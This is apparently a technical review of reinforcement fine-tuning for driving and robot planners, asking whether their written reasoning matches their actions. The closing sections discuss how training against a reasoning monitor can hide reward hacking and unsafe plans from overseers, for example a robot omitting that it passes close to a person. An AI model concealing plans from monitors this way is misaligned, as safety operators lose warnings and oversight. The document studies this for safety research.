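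The 200 scenes are split into six groups, which average about 33 scenes each. In a group that small, a checkpoint with no real advantage could easily win anywhere from a third to two thirds of the comparisons by chance. The judgments about reasoning also seem to come from a single annotator.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards either. According to Foutter and colleagues, NVIDIA's method also checks whether the reasoning and the action agree, and uses a judge to score the reasoning. The loose connection therefore appeared despite some pressure on the reasoning text.

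### A planner trained only on trajectory error

Foutter and colleagues started from a supervised checkpoint of their own planner and trained it with GRPO on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. The only reward was the negative of the trajectory error. They then tested the planner on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, using Gemini to apply the five checks on the links between image, text and path.

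| Measure | Supervised checkpoint | After training on trajectory error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error (lower is better) | 6.117 | 4.169 | −1.948 |
| Passed all five checks | 27.7% | 43.4% | +15.7 points |
| Description fits the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | +3.7 |
| Justification fits the scene | 68.5% | 72.7% | +4.2 |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | +0.4 |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | +13.5 |
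| Path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | +15.9 |

Trajectory error fell by almost a third, and the share of outputs that passed every check rose by more than half. On about 15,000 American scenes that the planner had not trained on, error also fell, from 5.475 to 3.745, and the share passing every check rose from 31.8% to 47.4%.

Nearly all of the improvement is in the two checks that involve the path. The three checks on the text alone, or on the text and the image, hardly changed. After training, almost half of the scene descriptions still failed to match the image.

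Better descriptions account for only about 3 of the 15.7 points gained in the overall score. At the supervised checkpoint, 48.0% of outputs had a description that fitted the image and 27.7% passed all five checks, so 58% of the outputs with a good description also passed the other four. After training, that share was 84%. If only this share had risen and the descriptions had not improved, the overall score would still have reached about 40%.

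The small gains for the text may still be real. With 20,000 scenes, a 3.7-point difference is too large to come from the choice of scenes. But the consistency scores come from only one of three trials, and Zhao and colleagues found large differences between training runs, so another run might show no gain or a bigger one. These are also the two checks on which Gemini's verdicts were least reliable.

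### How better driving can make the text look better

It would be natural to conclude that the planner learned to follow its reasoning. The scores can rise without that.

Gemini wrote the text in the demonstrations after seeing the expert's path, so the planner learned to write text that fits the expert's driving. The reward then trained the planner to produce paths like the expert's. As its paths get closer to the expert's, they will match the text more often, even if the planner never uses the text to choose a path.

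Suppose there are only two possible manoeuvres, braking and holding speed. The text names the expert's manoeuvre with probability $p$, and the path carries it out with probability $q$. If the two make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, the text and the path agree 56% of the time. If training raises $q$ to 0.8 without changing the text, they agree 68% of the time. Consistency rises by 12 percentage points even though, by construction, the text has no influence on the path.

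For example, the supervised planner might write "yield" at a junction and then output a jagged path that doesn't clearly slow down. After reinforcement fine-tuning, it might still write "yield" but output a smooth path that slows down like the expert's. Gemini would fail the first output and pass the second.

Vaguer writing could also have raised the score, since Gemini passes vague justifications and this reward did nothing to keep the text specific. Vagueness can't directly explain the rise for the manoeuvre labels, which come from a fixed list. The planner could have shifted towards labels that suit most paths, such as "lane keeping", but the paper doesn't report how often the planner used each label.

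A more encouraging explanation would also fit these scores. Training could have strengthened the label's influence on the path, so that the planner now carries out what it writes. Telling the two explanations apart would require editing the labels at both checkpoints and checking whether the path follows them more closely after training. The painted-hazard test can't make this comparison because it didn't include the supervised checkpoint.

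The improvement is still useful to someone monitoring a car, because when the planner writes "yield," the car is more likely than before to yield. The text may be less reliable in unusual situations, where it and the planned path could be wrong in different ways.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The training settings are unlikely to explain the difference in results, because they were similar. Both teams used GRPO with the same learning rate, for four or five passes through the data, and neither penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. The models, measurements and outputs differed much more.

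#### What each judge compared

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the option the model chose. The closest equivalent in the driving study is the check of whether the justification matches the manoeuvre label, which is also chosen from a list. Agreement on that check barely changed, from 95.1% to 95.5%, while agreement in Zhao and colleagues' study fell. The driving study's large increases came from checks on a path, which the spatial questions don't have.

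The two cases are not fully equivalent because the spatial reward scored the chosen option directly, while the driving reward scored only the path that came after the label. Picking a better label therefore raises a planner's reward only if the label changes the path.

The spatial curves also count a response only if its answer is correct. Rising accuracy should raise this score, so a decline is stronger evidence of a problem than it would be if the score ignored correctness. But the spatial judge scored traces without the image. A trace full of invented objects would pass if its conclusion matched the answer, so the spatial study does not show whether the descriptions got better or worse.

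#### Where each model started

The driving planner had already learned from demonstrations whose reasoning followed a fixed structure, while the Qwen model was a general assistant without that preparation. This difference fits the results from text models, where a few worked examples before GRPO made the trace matter more instead of less.

Training on reasoning before reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be enough to prevent mismatches, which still turned up among SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker. All four had supervised training first, and for the last three it included written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the models' supervised checkpoints, so it isn't clear whether reinforcement learning made the mismatches worse.

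The supervised planner also had a lot of room to improve, since only 27.7% of its outputs passed every check. A general assistant answering a multiple-choice question probably had much less, because it mostly has to repeat the conclusion it has written.

#### Whether the output or the text was the weaker part

These differences suggest a simple explanation for both studies' results, although neither paper tests it. An outcome reward improves the output but not the text, which narrows the gap in quality between them if the output starts out worse and creates one if they start out equally good.

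If the text is right with probability $p$ and the output with probability $q$, then at least $|p - q|$ of the time one is right and the other is wrong. They must disagree in those cases, so

$$P(\text{agree}) \le 1 - |p - q|$$

If a model always repeats the conclusion of its trace and is right 70% of the time, its consistency is 100%. If training then raises answer accuracy to 80% while trace accuracy stays at 70%, consistency can be at most 90%. It can stay at 100% only if the traces improve as well.

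In the driving study, the path was probably the weaker part at first. It did not match the planner's own manoeuvre label in 40% of outputs, so there was room for the reward to improve the match. Movement was also the weaker part in Wu and colleagues' robot arm.

If this explanation is right, training the planner for longer might make its path more reliable than its text, and consistency would then start to fall, as it did for the spatial questions. Foutter and colleagues could test this by comparing the written manoeuvre with the expert's at several checkpoints and measuring the path's accuracy at each one. A similar test would work for the spatial model if it scored each trace's conclusion separately from the answer.

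It also suggests that anyone monitoring a planner's reasoning should be concerned even when the car drives well. Any test drive would reveal a path that is clearly worse than the reasoning, but when the path is better than the reasoning, the car drives well despite its wrong explanations, so nobody has a reason to check them.

### Neither study shows a plateau

In some text models, reasoning traces became more revealing early in training and then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues tested enough checkpoints to see such a pattern, but they describe consistency falling further as training continued, with no early improvement. Their consistency score doesn't measure whether a model discloses a hint, so a model could become less consistent and still mention more of what influenced it.

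Foutter and colleagues report only the supervised and final checkpoints, so their results can't show whether consistency levelled off or peaked along the way.

For robot arms, the experiments described so far include no scores for the traces from both before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. Karnik and colleagues checked DeepThinkVLA's claims about the grasp, but only after that stage. Running the same check on the supervised checkpoint would be easy, since the policy works in simulation and the check needs only the text and the gripper's state. Someone may already have made this comparison for another policy. Without such results, the evidence on how outcome rewards change a robot arm's reasoning remains indirect.

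## Rewarding agreement between reasoning and action

An outcome reward gives a model no credit for writing a trace that matches its action. The common remedy is to have a judge score whether the text, the scene and the action agree, and to include that score in the reward. This usually raises agreement, sometimes by a lot. The reason for the increase is harder to determine, because the model can raise its score either by acting on its text or by writing text that fits the action it would have taken anyway.

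### A consistency bonus in the four-rollout example

In the earlier example with the cyclist turning off, the four rollouts had trajectory errors of 2, 3, 5 and 6 metres. Rollout A falsely claimed that the cyclist was moving into the lane and that the car would slow down, while rollout B described the cyclist correctly.

Suppose rollout C made the same false claim as A but did brake, and rollout D wrote that it would hold its speed and then swerved. A judge that compares the text with the path would pass B and C. The table shows what happens if each gets 3 points.

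| Rollout | Text | Path | Old reward | New reward | Old advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow down | Steady speed | −2 | −2 | +1.26 | +0.23 |
| B | Steady speed | Steady speed | −3 | 0 | +0.63 | +1.15 |
| C | Slow down | Brakes | −5 | −2 | −0.63 | +0.23 |
| D | Steady speed | Swerves | −6 | −6 | −1.26 | −1.61 |

The average reward is now −2.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.18. Rollout B scores highest, so training favours its accurate sentence most. But A's false sentence still has a positive weight, and training now encourages C, in which the car brakes for a cyclist who isn't in the way. A judge that also received the camera image could withhold the bonus from C. C's advantage would then be −0.73 and B's would rise to +1.36.

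Rollout A could earn the bonus in two ways. If the car braked as the text said, its path would be about as bad as C's, and the reward would be −5 + 3 = −2, no better than before. If the text said the car would hold its speed, the reward would be −2 + 3 = 1. Training therefore favours changing the text, which in this case makes the text true. But "the car will proceed with care" might earn the same 3 points, since it doesn't contradict the car's path. In rollout D the text was right and the path was wrong, so changing the path would earn the bonus and reduce the trajectory error.

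Unlike a pure outcome reward, a consistency reward systematically trains the text even when the text has no influence on the path. The model can raise its consistency score by learning to write text that predicts the path it works out from the image. It can also raise the score by choosing paths that fit the text already written, which could make the path depend more on the text.

### What the judge compares

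The simplest judges use only text. *Robix* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance planner that writes a thought and then a short command for a separate controller to carry out. After supervised training, the planner might correctly reason that a tissue belonged in the bin but then tell the robot to handle a paper cup. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the researchers therefore had a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compare each command with the thought before it, and gave a negative reward when they were inconsistent. The planner also earned rewards for correct formatting and for choosing the right command.

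This judge would approve reasoning that mentions a nonexistent cup followed by a command to pick it up, because the two agree. The reward for the correct command discourages this, at least where the training data contain a correct answer.

On unfamiliar tasks, reinforcement fine-tuning raised the share of correct commands from 77.1% to 85.4% for the 7-billion-parameter planner and from 83.5% to 86.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller planner got worse at handling user interruptions, falling from 84.2% to 78.6%. A version trained to give commands without written reasoning did better than either on interruptions, at 91.5%.

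Fang and colleagues give examples in which the commands fit the thoughts better after this stage, but their benchmark scores measure whether the commands are correct, not whether they fit the thoughts. They also added general visual-reasoning problems at the same stage and did not train a version without the consistency penalty, so the results can't show how much the penalty contributed.

Lumo-1, a policy that moves a two-armed robot directly, has a more elaborate reward. As the robotics company Astribot describes in *Mind to Hand* (2025), the policy writes about the task, draws a box around the object to pick up or marks points where it could put something down, sketches the grippers' paths on the image, and then outputs a movement. The consistency reward is

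$$r_{\mathrm{consistency}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\mathrm{text}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{text-spatial}}$$

A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, assigns both scores based on the image, the instruction, a reference text and the policy's output. The first score, $r_{\mathrm{text}}$, measures whether the policy's text is reasonable, and the second measures whether that text matches the locations the policy has marked.

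The arm's actual movement earns a separate reward for matching a demonstration:

$$r_{\mathrm{action}} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i \exp\!\big(-k_i\, f_i(a^{(i)}, \hat a^{(i)})\big)$$

The sum covers eight parts of the movement, such as the position of the left arm or the state of its gripper. For each part $i$, $f_i$ is the error at the last predicted time step, $k_i$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows, and $w_i$ is a weight the team chose by hand. Further rewards are based on comparing the boxes, points and sketched paths with correct ones.

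Astribot describes this stage as aligning reasoning with action, but much of the alignment is indirect. The text has to resemble a reference and fit the marks on the image, while the movement has to resemble the demonstration that the reference describes. The text and the movement can therefore come to agree without the text guiding the movement, as with the driving planner trained only on trajectory error.

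Astribot's results give some reason to suspect this. The policy can also run in a shorter mode, where it writes only its current sub-task. On about 950,000 validation samples, reinforcement fine-tuning raised the action score from 64.4% to 68.8% with full reasoning and from 63.8% to 68.4% in the shorter mode. The extra reasoning therefore made almost no difference to how well the movements matched the demonstrations. However, these were mostly ordinary pick-and-place scenes, and *Mind to Hand* gives examples of the shorter mode misreading a complicated instruction that full reasoning handled correctly. The paper reports a total reward and scores for the boxes, points, paths and actions, but no separate score for consistency.

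NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* includes a judge that compares the model's reasoning trace with a reference trace for the same scene. Under the judge's instructions, which Foutter and colleagues reproduce, a trace gets 5 points if its behaviour and causal reasoning fully match the reference, 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and 0 if it is unrelated or opposite. This rewards the model for matching an annotator's explanation. A model could score 5 and then drive a different path from the one its reasoning describes, so NVIDIA's method also includes rule-based checks of whether the reasoning and the action agree.

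### A bonus without a separate judge

A language model can also estimate how well a trace supports an answer without writing a verdict. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions about first-person videos of everyday tasks. For example, the model answering the questions is shown a video of someone cooking and chooses what the person should do next. The task involves no physical action by the model, but a household robot would need the same kind of judgment.

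With a pure outcome reward, the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one response about a golf video, the model's reasoning suggested moving the ball to the tee, but its answer was to hit the ball with the club.

GRPO-CARE keeps a second copy of the model, called the reference model, and updates it slowly as training proceeds. For every response with a correct answer, the reference model reads the question, the video and the trace. The method then records the average probability that the reference model gives to each token of the answer:

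$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\pi_\phi(y_{i,t}\mid x, z_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question with its video, $z_i$ is the trace, $y_i$ is the answer, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi_\phi$ is the reference model. The method caps $p_i$ at 0.95 and compares it with the average for the other correct answers in the group. The total reward is

$$r_i = r_{\mathrm{acc},i} + r_{\mathrm{format},i} + 0.5\, r_{\mathrm{acc},i}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\min(p_i, 0.95) \ge \bar p - 0.01\big]$$

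where $r_{\mathrm{acc},i}$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\bar p$ is the average capped probability, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four responses are all correct and their probabilities are 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. After capping, the average is about 0.74, so the first two responses earn the extra half point.

Comparing responses within a group is sensible because, if the video makes the answer obvious, the probability is high for every response and no trace stands out. But a trace that ends by naming the answer will also produce a high probability, whatever reasoning came before it. The comparison is also relative, so the best of four poor traces still earns a bonus.

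The table compares this reward with several alternatives. GPT-4.1 judged consistency as the share of responses in which the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar kitchens | Accuracy, new settings and tasks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, with penalty for drift | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| Outcome reward, no penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
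| Bonus proportional to $p_i$ | 56.6% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the reference model, given the trace, writes the right answer | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

GRPO-CARE raised consistency by 24.5 points over the standard method, but about half of that gain came from removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. According to the team, traces are much longer than answers, so the penalty mostly limits changes to the trace, and the answer can improve while the reasoning stays much the same. The penalty can't be the only cause of inconsistency, because Zhao and colleagues' spatial reasoner became less consistent without one.

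The method with the highest consistency was not the most accurate, so a designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for consistency. The consistency scores come from GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so they are more convincing than scores from the judge that supplied the reward. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it can't show how much of the original inconsistency the outcome reward caused.

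### The Pinocchio critic

Foutter and colleagues built a critic for every link from the camera image to the path. They begin with a constrained problem, in which the planner should drive as accurately as possible while each link stays consistent almost all the time:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[-\mathrm{ADE}(a, a^{*})] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(u,v)] \ge 1-\epsilon_{u,v}$$

$R(u,v)$ is 1 if the parts $u$ and $v$ agree, as in the five checks described earlier, and $\epsilon_{u,v}$ is the share of failures allowed for that link. Nobody can observe $R$ directly during training, so the critic, Pinocchio, estimates the probability $c_\phi(u,v)$ that the two parts agree. The constraints then become terms in the objective:

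$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\mathrm{ADE}(a, a^{*}) + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c_\phi(u,v)\Big]$$

In principle, the weights $\lambda_{u,v}$ could rise during training for links that fail too often. Foutter and colleagues left this for future work and kept the weights fixed, so training does not force the planner to meet the constraints. Their reward gives equal weight to trajectory error, the sum of the five logarithms, and a format score of +1 for a well-formed output or −10 for a malformed one.

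Because of the logarithm, a single clear contradiction lowers the reward sharply. If the critic gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If it gives four links 0.99 and the fifth 0.01, the sum is about −4.6. With equal weights, that one link lowers the reward as much as 4.6 metres of trajectory error would, which is slightly more than the finished planner's average error. But raising a link from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1, so the reward gives little incentive to turn an acceptable explanation into a precise one.

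#### Training the critic

The critic learned from 40,000 driving records, 10,000 from each of four sources:

- Gemini's annotations of expert driving, which are mostly consistent.
- The supervised planner's own outputs, with its natural mistakes.
- Records in which the team replaced the description, justification, manoeuvre or path with one from another scene.
- Records in which Gemini introduced a subtle contradiction, for example by changing a crossing vehicle in the description to a parked one.

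For the last group, Gemini was instructed to avoid contradictions that a simple word search could find. This should help the critic learn to compare meanings.

Gemini then labelled every link in all 40,000 records as consistent or inconsistent, and the team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to reproduce the labels. On 250 held-out annotations, the fine-tuned model's balanced accuracy was 87% overall and lowest on the two links that need the image, at 81% for the description and 78% for the justification.

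During reinforcement fine-tuning, the critic stayed fixed while the planner changed. The critic scored roughly 6.4 million outputs, from about 100,000 scenes with 16 outputs per scene and four passes through the data. This gave the planner many chances to find wording that the critic would wrongly accept.

#### Comparison with other rewards

Foutter and colleagues trained four other planners from the same supervised checkpoint. One was trained with only the trajectory reward. For another, VLM-Judge, an untrained copy of the model behind Pinocchio gave scores using NVIDIA's 0-to-5 instructions. The judge's inputs were the camera image, the reference text and path, and the planner's text and path. The last two, ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap, were rewarded for depending on their traces.

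The table shows results on the German test scenes. The first column gives the critic's balanced accuracy for each link.

| Measure | Critic accuracy | Trajectory only | VLM-Judge | ADE-Reason | ADE-Swap | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error | – | 4.169 | 4.282 | 5.546 | 4.196 | 4.324 |
| Passed all five checks | – | 43.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 43.9% | 61.4% |
| Description fits the image | 81% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 45.7% | 55.6% | 69.2% |
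| Justification fits the scene | 78% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 94% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 88% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 51.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the justification | 90% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 38.0% | 58.3% | 71.1% |

The Pinocchio planner's pass rate on all five checks was 18 percentage points higher than the trajectory-only planner's, and its trajectory error was 3.7% higher. That is a good trade if the extra agreement is real. The Pinocchio planner led VLM-Judge by only 3.9 points, and by 2.4 points on American scenes (64.8% against 62.4%). VLM-Judge, an off-the-shelf model with a one-page rubric, therefore achieved most of the improvement without the critic's 40,000 labelled records.

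The two judges improved different links. VLM-Judge could compare the planner's text with a reference written for the same scene, and the planner trained with it described scenes more accurately. Pinocchio had no reference and relied on its weaker reading of the image, but it scored the links to the path directly, and the planner trained with it did best on those links. The obvious next experiment would be to combine the two judges.

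Even the Pinocchio planner produced a path that contradicted its justification in 29% of cases, so someone monitoring the car by reading its text would still be misled quite often.

#### Gemini as both teacher and examiner

Gemini labelled the data that trained the critic and also scored the finished planners. The critic learned to predict Gemini's labels, and the planner learned to score well with the critic, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

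This could happen through vague text. The critic would have learned Gemini's leniency towards vague justifications, so a planner would earn more reward by becoming vaguer, and Gemini would then score it as more consistent. Foutter and colleagues don't report how specific the justifications were before and after training.

The comparison with VLM-Judge is the most exposed to this problem, because that judge was not trained on Gemini's verdicts. The 3.9-point lead came from a single trial and could easily reflect that difference in training. The 18-point lead over the trajectory-only planner is less likely to come from Gemini's preferences alone. VLM-Judge also beat that planner by 14 points without learning from Gemini's labels, although Gemini had written its reference texts. It would help to have people score a few hundred outputs from each planner without knowing which planner produced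 them.

### The inserted-hazard test

The strongest claim for the Pinocchio reward is that it helps the planner respond to rare dangers. Foutter and colleagues report that, in the 66 scenes with painted hazards, it improved responsiveness by 1.6 times over Alpamayo 1.5. The table converts their percentages into numbers of scenes.

| Planner | Text responded properly | Path responded properly | Text and path agreed with each other and the hazard |
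|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 (18.2%) | 21 (31.8%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| VLM-Judge | 6 (9.1%) | 14 (21.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Trajectory only | 11 (16.7%) | 16 (24.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 (16.9%) | 10 (15.4%) | 3 (4.6%) |

The 1.6-fold improvement is 7.6% against 4.6%, or about 5 scenes against 3. (Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes better than 66, perhaps because Gemini couldn't score one of them.) If two equally good planners had eight successes between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 5 to 3 about 73% of the time. The result is compatible with a real improvement but is very weak evidence for one.

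The Pinocchio planner's paths responded in 21 scenes, the most of any planner, compared with 16 for the trajectory-only planner and 10 for Alpamayo. The lead over Alpamayo is harder to attribute to chance, but the trajectory-only planner is the fairer comparison because Alpamayo is a different model with different training.

There is also little sign that the Pinocchio planner's text guided its response. Gemini gave full marks for agreement in 5 scenes, and the same rough calculation as for the trajectory-only planner gives about $12 \times 21 / 66 \approx 3.8$ by chance.

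The VLM-Judge planner responded to the fewest hazards in its text, although its descriptions of ordinary scenes were the most accurate. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason is that rewarding resemblance to reference texts from ordinary driving may teach a planner to write what is usually true on such roads, which rarely includes hazards such as a burning car.

### Rewarding reliance on the trace

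Consistency rewards don't establish whether the model uses its reasoning text, but training could reward that use directly. Yu and colleagues had some success with this in text puzzles, adding a score for the trace's causal importance to the reward without reducing accuracy. ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap are similar attempts for driving.

#### ADE-Reason

ADE-Reason compares how probable the planner finds its own path with and without the trace:

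$$r_{\mathrm{reason}} = \tanh\!\big(10\,[\log p_\theta(\hat a \mid o, z) - \log p_\theta(\hat a \mid o)]\big)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the path the planner produced, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. The reward is positive if the trace increases the planner's confidence in that path.

Only 25.0% of its outputs passed all five checks, down from 27.7% at the supervised checkpoint. The path matched the justification in 38.0% of cases, down from 43.2%. Trajectory error improved slightly but stayed far above the trajectory-only planner's.

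One possible reason is that most outputs may have earned nearly the maximum reward, which would leave GRPO with little to compare. The formula adds the logarithms over all 24 waypoints, so if the trace makes each waypoint just 1.3% more probable, the difference is about 0.3 and the reward is 0.995. The planner had also only learned to output a path after a trace, so removing the trace probably lowers its confidence whatever the trace contains. Checking the spread of rewards within each group would test this explanation.

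The reward also doesn't measure whether the text or path is good. A planner that writes "turn right" where it should turn left, and then confidently turns right, receives the full reward.

#### ADE-Swap

ADE-Swap replaces the trace instead of removing it. It keeps a store of justifications and manoeuvres from other outputs and picks five that call for a different manoeuvre. It then measures how much less probable the planner finds its own path after reading them:

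$$r_{\mathrm{swap}} = \tanh\!\Big(10\,\Big[p_\theta(\hat a \mid o, z) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_\theta(\hat a \mid o, \tilde z^{(k)})\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde z^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th replacement, and $p_\theta$ is now the geometric mean of the probabilities of the 24 waypoints, so it doesn't shrink as the path gets longer. If the average probability is 0.60 with the original trace and 0.55 with the replacements, the reward is $\tanh(0.5)$, or about 0.46. The reward builds something close to the trace-editing test for faithfulness into training.

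The results were almost the same as with the trajectory reward alone. Trajectory error was 4.196, and 43.9% of outputs passed every check. The path matched the justification slightly less often, in 58.3% of cases compared with 59.1%.

The five checks don't show that the reward failed to make the planner use its text, because they don't test for that. Foutter and colleagues didn't edit the finished planners' traces, so nobody measured the effect that ADE-Swap was designed to produce.

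A planner might score high without using the meaning of the text. The replacement justifications can come from other scenes, so they may describe traffic lights or lorries that aren't in the image, and this mismatch might make the planner less confident in its path. Replacements written for the same scene, like the counterfactual justifications Gemini wrote for the critic's training data, would make a better test.

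Foutter and colleagues also don't specify whether they added the ADE-Reason, ADE-Swap and VLM-Judge scores to the trajectory reward or replaced it with them. This matters most for ADE-Reason. If its score replaced the trajectory reward, the inaccurate paths are unsurprising, but if they used both, adding the ADE-Reason score made the paths less accurate despite the trajectory reward.

#### Choosing reasoning that predicts the action

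*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) selects reasoning that predicts the action. ADE-Reason also favours predictive text, but that text has to predict the planner's own path, which may be wrong. Selecting reasoning that predicts the action from a good demonstration avoids rewarding a planner for being confident in a mistake.

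Selection of this kind can remove text that has no bearing on the movement, but text can predict an action without causing it.

### When agreement comes with shortcuts

Zhao and colleagues tested a consistency reward on the kind of spatial reasoning model whose answers had become less consistent with its reasoning traces under an outcome reward. The new reward restored agreement between the two. But when they combined it with training data that included misleading captions and traces, the model ended up relying on shortcuts.

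A reward for agreement can't rule this out by itself. If the judge compares only the trace's conclusion with the answer, a model can use any shortcut to pick an answer, state it as the conclusion, and then repeat it as the answer. The answer reward discourages this only where the shortcut gives wrong answers on the training questions. A judge that also checks the reasoning against the image is more likely to catch such traces, but Pinocchio was least accurate at reading the image.

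## What could happen when a monitor of the reasoning enters the reward

The judges described so far check whether a robot's text fits the scene and the movement. An engineer might also want a judge that lowers the reward when the reasoning trace contains a bad plan, such as running a red light. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) and several other recent papers report that, in text models, strong training against such a monitor can remove the signs of reward hacking from the trace while the hacking continues. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports that a near-zero monitor score does not establish good behaviour, since runs that differed only in their random seed all reached near-zero scores but ranged from occasional to almost constant hacking.

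As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a robot or driving policy trained with a reasoning monitor in its reward. Any forecast for embodied models therefore has to be based on results from text models, one study of vision-language models, and the way embodied rewards work.

### Mismatch and misconduct

A consistency critic lowers the reward when text, scene and action disagree, while a misbehaviour monitor lowers it when the text reveals something bad. The monitor therefore penalises an accurate account of a bad action, but the critic does not.

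Suppose a robot has to carry a box past a person. Passing close by takes 8 seconds and a wide detour takes 12. The reward is minus the number of seconds, and a judge subtracts 5 points whenever it objects. In the last column, a sensor replaces the judge and subtracts 5 points whenever the robot comes too close.

| Text | Route | Speed only | With misbehaviour monitor | With consistency critic | With distance sensor |
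|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass close to the person" | Close | −8 | −13 | −8 | −13 |
| "Carry the box to the table" | Close | −8 | −8 | −8 | −13 |
| "Keep well clear of the person" | Close | −8 | −8 | −13 | −13 |
| "Keep well clear of the person" | Wide | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

With the misbehaviour monitor, the detour scores higher than openly passing close, as the engineer wanted. But passing close and leaving it out of the text scores 4 points higher than the detour. The critic penalises the false statement, but not the accurate or vague one. Using both judges doesn't help, because the vague text passes both. The detour scores highest only with the sensor.

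This example leaves out the difficulties of training, including whether the policy ever samples the vague text. But it shows that a critic gives the policy no incentive to either conceal or disclose a bad plan.

A critic also has to be good enough to notice a mismatch. *CLARity* (2025), a paper on consistency rewards for language models, warns that very small judge models miss inconsistencies. Models with about 7 billion parameters can find them, but may lack the subject knowledge to tell real reasoning from a plausible shortcut. The paper's remedy is to first teach the model being trained to write out its reasoning about each option, which is easier to check, and then add the consistency reward. A robot's trace could similarly include a required field for the distance the robot will keep from each person. The vague text in the table would then be incomplete, and a critic could compare the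 stated distance with the real one.

### When the text reward conflicts with the outcome reward

Training on the trace does not always make it less informative. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for predicting when it will. They split the reward into two parts:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{out}}(a) + \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{text}}(z)$$

The first part depends only on the final output $a$, and the second only on the trace $z$. The outcome reward shapes the computation the model needs to get a good result, while the text reward shapes the words. The framework sorts pairs of rewards into three classes:

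- **Aligned:** writing text that scores well makes the model do computations that also improve the outcome. Rewarding sound steps in a proof is an example.
- **Orthogonal:** some text scores well and still describes the computation accurately. If the text reward only asks for capital letters, a model can describe a plan to cheat in capitals.
- **In conflict:** text that scores well cannot describe the computation that the outcome reward calls for.

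Kaufmann and colleagues classified reward pairs before training and then tested their predictions on two text tasks. In one, the monitor looked for reasoning about planting a backdoor in code. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the monitor tried to follow its count. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which could explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even though the reward favoured it.

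The tests support the framework, but they cover only two tasks, and both involve text that the model needs for its answer. Applying the framework to robots is an inference.

**A consistency critic with a trajectory reward** doesn't fit the formula exactly, because the critic's score depends on both the text and the path. The two rewards should usually be aligned or orthogonal, since an accurate account of a good path passes the critic. They could conflict if the planner relies on a shortcut, such as slowing at zigzag lines whether or not a pedestrian is there. An accurate trace would cite the lines, but a judge that compares it with a reference text about a pedestrian would score it low, so the planner would get more reward by citing the pedestrian. A critic without a reference, such as Pinocchio, might accept either reason.

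**A penalty on unsafe-sounding plans conflicts with a reward for speed** wherever the fastest movement is unsafe, as in the box example. In an empty corridor the two are orthogonal, because the robot can go straight ahead and say so. A short test in easy scenes could therefore miss the conflict.

The effect of **a length penalty** depends on how much information the text has to hold. "Yield to the cyclist" is short and may describe the decision well enough, but a robot that has to remember which of ten drawers it has searched needs more text. In the coin-flip task, one of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty, and the model used abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. Robots face similar pressure because generating text delays movement, and some recent policies have replaced the text entirely with vectors.

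Hiding a plan might also be easier for a robot than for a text model. A language model solving a hard problem tends to write down the steps it needs, so a reward that discourages writing them hurts its performance. Some robot policies hardly need their text, and if the movement doesn't depend on it, even a small penalty from the monitor could determine what the policy writes. Removing a sentence that revealed the plan would then matter less to the robot's movement, but a safety operator would still lose any warning the sentence gave.

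### The nearest experiment

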